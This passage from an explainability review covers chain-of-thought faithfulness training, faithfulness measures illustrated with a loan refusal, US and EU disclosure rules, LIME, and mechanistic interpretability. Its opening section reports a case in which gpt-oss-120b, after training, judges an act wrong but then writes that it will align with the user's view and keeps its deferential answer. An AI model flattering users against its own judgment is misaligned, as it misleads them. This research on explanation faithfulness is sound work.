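### Training models to explain themselves

Training can make models mention hints much more reliably. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for chains of thought that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. If a chain of thought fails this test, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence and is then trained on the rewritten version.

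In one question, a user asks whether it was wrong for a woman to eat the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it, and adds that it probably wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and described the act as minor. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. The training improved the explanation but did not make the model less deferential.

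On a set of logic questions, a reader of the chain of thought could detect 87% of influential hints, up from 12%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. The improvement carried over to kinds of hints that the researchers had left out of training, but not to hints *against* an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For those, a combined measure of detection and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for ordinary hints.

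The method also helped much less on questions without planted hints. When the changed question was just a related one, predictions improved by only about 2 percentage points. On two of four datasets, this improvement came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from its reasoning becoming more informative. The reward depends only on whether the text predicts the answers, so an account like the schoolbook description of addition would receive the full reward.

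Karvonen and colleagues used more varied training data, from thousands of experiments like the one with the renamed parameters. They trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given change to the prompt would change their behaviour. This skill carried over to new sources of prompts and to planted hints, and the models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors, but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

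## How closely an explanation must match the mechanism

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is right about the model, and faithful if it accurately represents the model. "Cat because of the whiskers" is plausible for almost any picture of a cat, even if the network relied on a sofa in the picture. A complete list of the network's multiplications is faithful, but nobody could follow it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for software that detects fake reviews, says that users may find an accurate account of the model opaque or arbitrary, while the accounts they find useful may have little connection with what the model did.

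An explanation can be faithful to a classifier's decision, to the score behind the decision, or to the steps that led to the score, so anyone who calls an explanation faithful should specify which they mean. How much detail it needs depends on who is asking. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, describes a system that assesses credit risk. A bank teller only needs to know what kind of data to enter and which output to pass on. A developer who wants to improve the system has to identify the internal variables that turn inputs into outputs.

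Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe the choice of detail as a trade-off. A good explanation minimises

mismatch with the model + λ × size of the explanation

where a larger λ favours shorter explanations. Someone debugging a model needs a small λ, and someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction can accept a larger one. The mismatch is hard to measure, however, because there is usually no correct explanation on record to compare with.

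### One loan refusal

An example slightly extended from Shanklin and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. Four factors count against a loan applicant: a short credit history, high use of available credit, missed payments, and many recent inquiries (checks by other lenders). The lender's model gives a risk score. A short history and high credit use add 4 points together but nothing alone. Missed payments add 3 points and inquiries add 2.5, so the applicant scores 9.5. The lender refuses anyone who scores 6 or more.

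| Factor corrected | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | refuse |
| Short history | 5.5 | approve |
| High credit use | 5.5 | approve |
| Missed payments | 6.5 | refuse |
| Recent inquiries | 7 | refuse |

### Three measures that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues compare several published measures of faithfulness, including these three:

infidelity = average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²
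sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)
comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Here s(x) is the score for the input x. Infidelity tests a list of attributions, φ. For each change I to the input, φ·I is the drop in the score that the attributions predict, and the measure compares it with the actual drop. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a rationale R, such as the two features with the highest attributions. A faithful explanation should have low infidelity, low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. The sufficiency measure is much weaker than the sufficiency claim, since it uses only one altered input and the claim covers every input that has the named features.

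In the loan example, removing a factor means replacing its value with that of an applicant who has none of the four problems and scores 0. The infidelity calculation changes one factor at a time. The table compares three lists of attributions that differ only in how they assign the 4 points that history and credit use add together.

| Credit for the joint 4 points | Two highest factors | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
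|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to history and 4 to credit use | history, credit use | **0** | 5.5 | 4 |
| 2 to each | missed payments, inquiries | 2 | **4** | 5.5 |
| 4 to history, 0 to credit use | history, missed payments | 4 | 6.5 | **7** |

A different explanation ranks first on each measure. The bottom row does best on comprehensiveness because removing the short history alone cancels the joint 4 points. It does worst on sufficiency because a short history adds nothing without high credit use. None of these results is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues use a different example to prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

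All three measures compare only the model's outputs, so none of them tests whether an explanation describes how the model computes those outputs. One model might multiply a number for history by a number for credit use. Another might check the history first and look at credit use only if the history is short. If the two models always give the same scores, the measures give any explanation the same results for both models, even if it correctly describes only one of them.

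### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. Some of the measures check whether attributions predict changes in the score, others check whether altering the named features changes the score, and the rest check whether the score stays about the same when only the named features remain or when the others change.

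Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the disagreement about faithfulness. Researchers might have rival ideas of what it is, they might share one idea but define it precisely in different ways, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. But a highlighted phrase in a film review is ambiguous. It could mean that the label depends on the phrase or that the phrase alone is enough to produce the label. Until someone chooses between these meanings, there is no single answer to whether the explanation is faithful, and the choice should depend on what people will use the explanation for.

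This is convincing for the eight measures, but the common form allows only measures based on the model's outputs. A researcher who requires an explanation to match the model's intermediate activations, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do for what they call explanatory faithfulness, has a different idea of accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that such a disagreement would be about what accuracy means, and they limit their conclusion to measures of the kind they studied.

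### What US lenders must disclose

Loan refusals are a good test of the argument because the law restricts what the explanation must claim. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, US lenders must accurately report the factors they considered or scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The interpretation doesn't prescribe one method for choosing the reasons. For example, a lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

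In 2022 the CFPB stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much other guidance. The April 2026 revision of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, removed the "effects test" for practices with discriminatory results. Neither change affected the duty, which rests on the statute and the official interpretation.

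The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances next time. A 1976 Senate report argued that lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose which reasons a refusal notice lists, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related features into factors, calculates their Shapley values using an approved applicant as the baseline, and lists the factors with the highest values. If that approved applicant has none of the four problems, missed payments get 3 points, inquiries get 2.5, and history and credit use get 2 each. A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Correcting either one would not change the refusal, but correcting either history or credit use, which the notice omits, would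 have led to approval. If the credit-use figure is a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues think lenders should use a different baseline, an applicant who only just qualified, because a notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this baseline, but their own illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every factor. In the loan example, someone whose only problems are missed payments and inquiries scores 5.5 and just qualifies. The refused applicant has 4 more points than that person, all from history and credit use, so the notice would name those two factors.

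How to divide a joint effect is harder to settle. Splitting the 4 points avoids counting them twice, but it can hide the correction that would help most. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can miss a joint effect. If a lender adds a penalty when *either* of two problems is present, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open. For this applicant, a notice listing all four factors would solve the problem, since the CFPB objects only to giving more than four reasons.

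### What EU law adds

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar duty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because her creditworthiness was too low according to an automated assessment. EU data protection law entitles people in this position to meaningful information about the logic involved.

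The court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs both sides' interests.

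A US lender may list "credit history" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The EU judgment requires more explanation, and a counterfactual such as "we would have approved you if you had been using less of your available credit" might satisfy it. That counterfactual is true of the applicant in the example and more useful than the notice that names missed payments and inquiries. But it would be equally true of any model with the same outputs. So although the court referred to the procedure actually applied, the kind of explanation it suggested doesn't test how the model reached its decision.

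### Can one model explain another?

Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original, such as the weighted sum that LIME fits. Critics object that such explanations are only rationalizations. Boris Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they offer "ersatz understanding", because the reasons they give are not necessarily the reasons for the prediction. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs the objection as follows:

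1. The explaining model computes a different function from the original.
2. It doesn't reproduce the original's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these shortcomings probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, such explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. Scientists often learn from models they know to be false in some respects, which philosophers call idealizations. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this has almost no effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Biologists have used a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food. No real bat population is like that, but the model shows how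 sharing can benefit the sharer over time.

Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies can have the same three benefits as idealizations in science. They make LIME's model simple enough to follow. They mark features as unimportant by giving them zero weight, even if the original model uses them slightly. They also direct attention to the patterns people care about, such as the effect of a small change in income.

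The loan refusal is a favourable case for this view. Suppose LIME considers only the applicant and the four versions with one factor corrected. The weighted sum that fits their scores is

score = −4 + 4 × history + 4 × credit use + 3 × missed payments + 2.5 × inquiries

with 1 for each problem the person has and 0 for each one they don't. This is wrong about how the lender's model works, because it gives history and credit use separate effects. But it predicts the right score for every single correction. Across all 16 combinations of the four factors, it gives the right score for 12 and the right decision for all 16.

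The formula is still misleading about some changes. It predicts that correcting both history and credit use would lower the score by 8 points, but the actual drop is 4. People can therefore rely on it to find out which single correction would help, but not whether the two factors interact. The third premise of the objection is too general, since a false model can answer some questions correctly. But this defence doesn't cover every LIME explanation. Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle, and accepts that explanation methods often disagree and that people can manipulate some of them. He also holds that if a lender gives low income as the reason for a refusal, low income must have driven the decision.

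### A test for idealizations

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that false models can be useful, but asks how to tell a successful idealization from a deceptive one. Her example of a failure is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while allowing nitrogen from farms to spread much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the simplification was later dropped.

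The ideal gas law succeeds because it distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan proposes ways to test whether an explanation of a model does the same:

- **Map:** the explaining model gives the same output as the original for every input.
- **Elimination:** removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, alone or together, leaves the original model's output unchanged.
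- **Probability:** one of these rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

LIME's formula for the loan passes the map test for decisions, since it gets all 16 right. But an explanation that shows the applicant only the two factors with the largest weights, history and credit use, fails the elimination test. It treats missed payments and inquiries as irrelevant, yet removing both lowers the score to 4, which means approval. Every other two-factor explanation also fails, because no two factors add up to 6 points. An explanation that names history, credit use and missed payments passes, because the applicant would still score 7 without the inquiries.

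For yes/no factors like these, passing the elimination test means the named features are sufficient for the decision. That may be more than an explanation needs, since the US notices require only the weak reading of "because".

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealizations. In one comparison, even the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. Other researchers built models for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important feature. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly. Solvers that look for sufficient reasons come close to doing this, but they work only for small networks.

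Passing such a test is also not enough if people misunderstand the explanation. Unlike physicists, who know what the ideal gas law leaves out, most loan applicants don't know what is missing from a list of reasons. Sullivan therefore adds a check on whether users understand the explanation's purpose and limits. The lender could also tell this applicant that correcting either the credit history or the credit use would have been enough for approval.

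### Explaining a decision by beliefs and aims

Zerilli defends simplified explanations on different grounds. When a council bans tall buildings, it gives two or three reasons, such as a wish to protect nearby parks, and nobody expects it to explain what happened in the councillors' brains. People judge human decisions by beliefs and aims like these, and Zerilli argues that the same standard should normally apply to machines that take over such decisions. The explanation must be short and must let people predict the system's other decisions much better than chance.

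For the loan refusal, an explanation of this kind might be that the system treats a short history combined with high credit use as a sign of likely default, treats missed payments and inquiries as further signs, and aims to turn down people likely to default. A financial adviser could use this to judge whether the refusal was reasonable. Zerilli's own example is a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Someone who knows that the network treated snow as a sign of a wolf can reject its reasoning without knowing its weights.

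This standard allows explanations that name the wrong feature. Zerilli considers a case like Rudin's, in which an explanation cites race although the model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. The explanation would be somewhat misleading, but he thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would draw attention to the correlation. It may be valuable to someone investigating discrimination, but a US lender could not give such a reason for a refusal, since the reasons must relate to factors that the system scored.

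Zerilli accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation. One model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were *more* likely to recover, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. Nobody could learn that reason from the model's "belief" about asthma. People also need to know more about how a system works to repair or improve it.

### When the internal steps matter

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety is another such case. They criticise the usual practice of choosing a separate explanation method for each situation, because the results don't together explain how the system works as a whole. Without such an explanation, it is hard to predict what the system will do with unfamiliar inputs, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

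One example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heat map could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers studying the network's internal features found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and predicts similar ones with other labels. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous.

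The lender's model could have a similar hidden weakness. Suppose the software records a missing credit file as a history of zero months, so everyone who has recently moved to the country counts as having a short history. LIME's formula and the explanation by beliefs and aims could both fit every past applicant and still not reveal this. Someone might discover it before any newcomers applied by examining what the internal feature for "short history" responds to. Running the model on an empty file could also reveal it, but only if someone thought to try that.

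Kästner and Crook also cite the EU's AI Act, which requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to properly understand their capacities and limitations. They take this to require detailed knowledge of a system's internal organisation, but the passage they quote doesn't mention internal organisation, and extensive testing might be enough for some systems. They accept that studying a whole network takes far more time and money than applying LIME, and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They see the two approaches as complementary. The refused applicant can find out what to correct from the model's outputs alone, while the lender has more reason to study the model's internal organisation before using it on people unlike its past customers.
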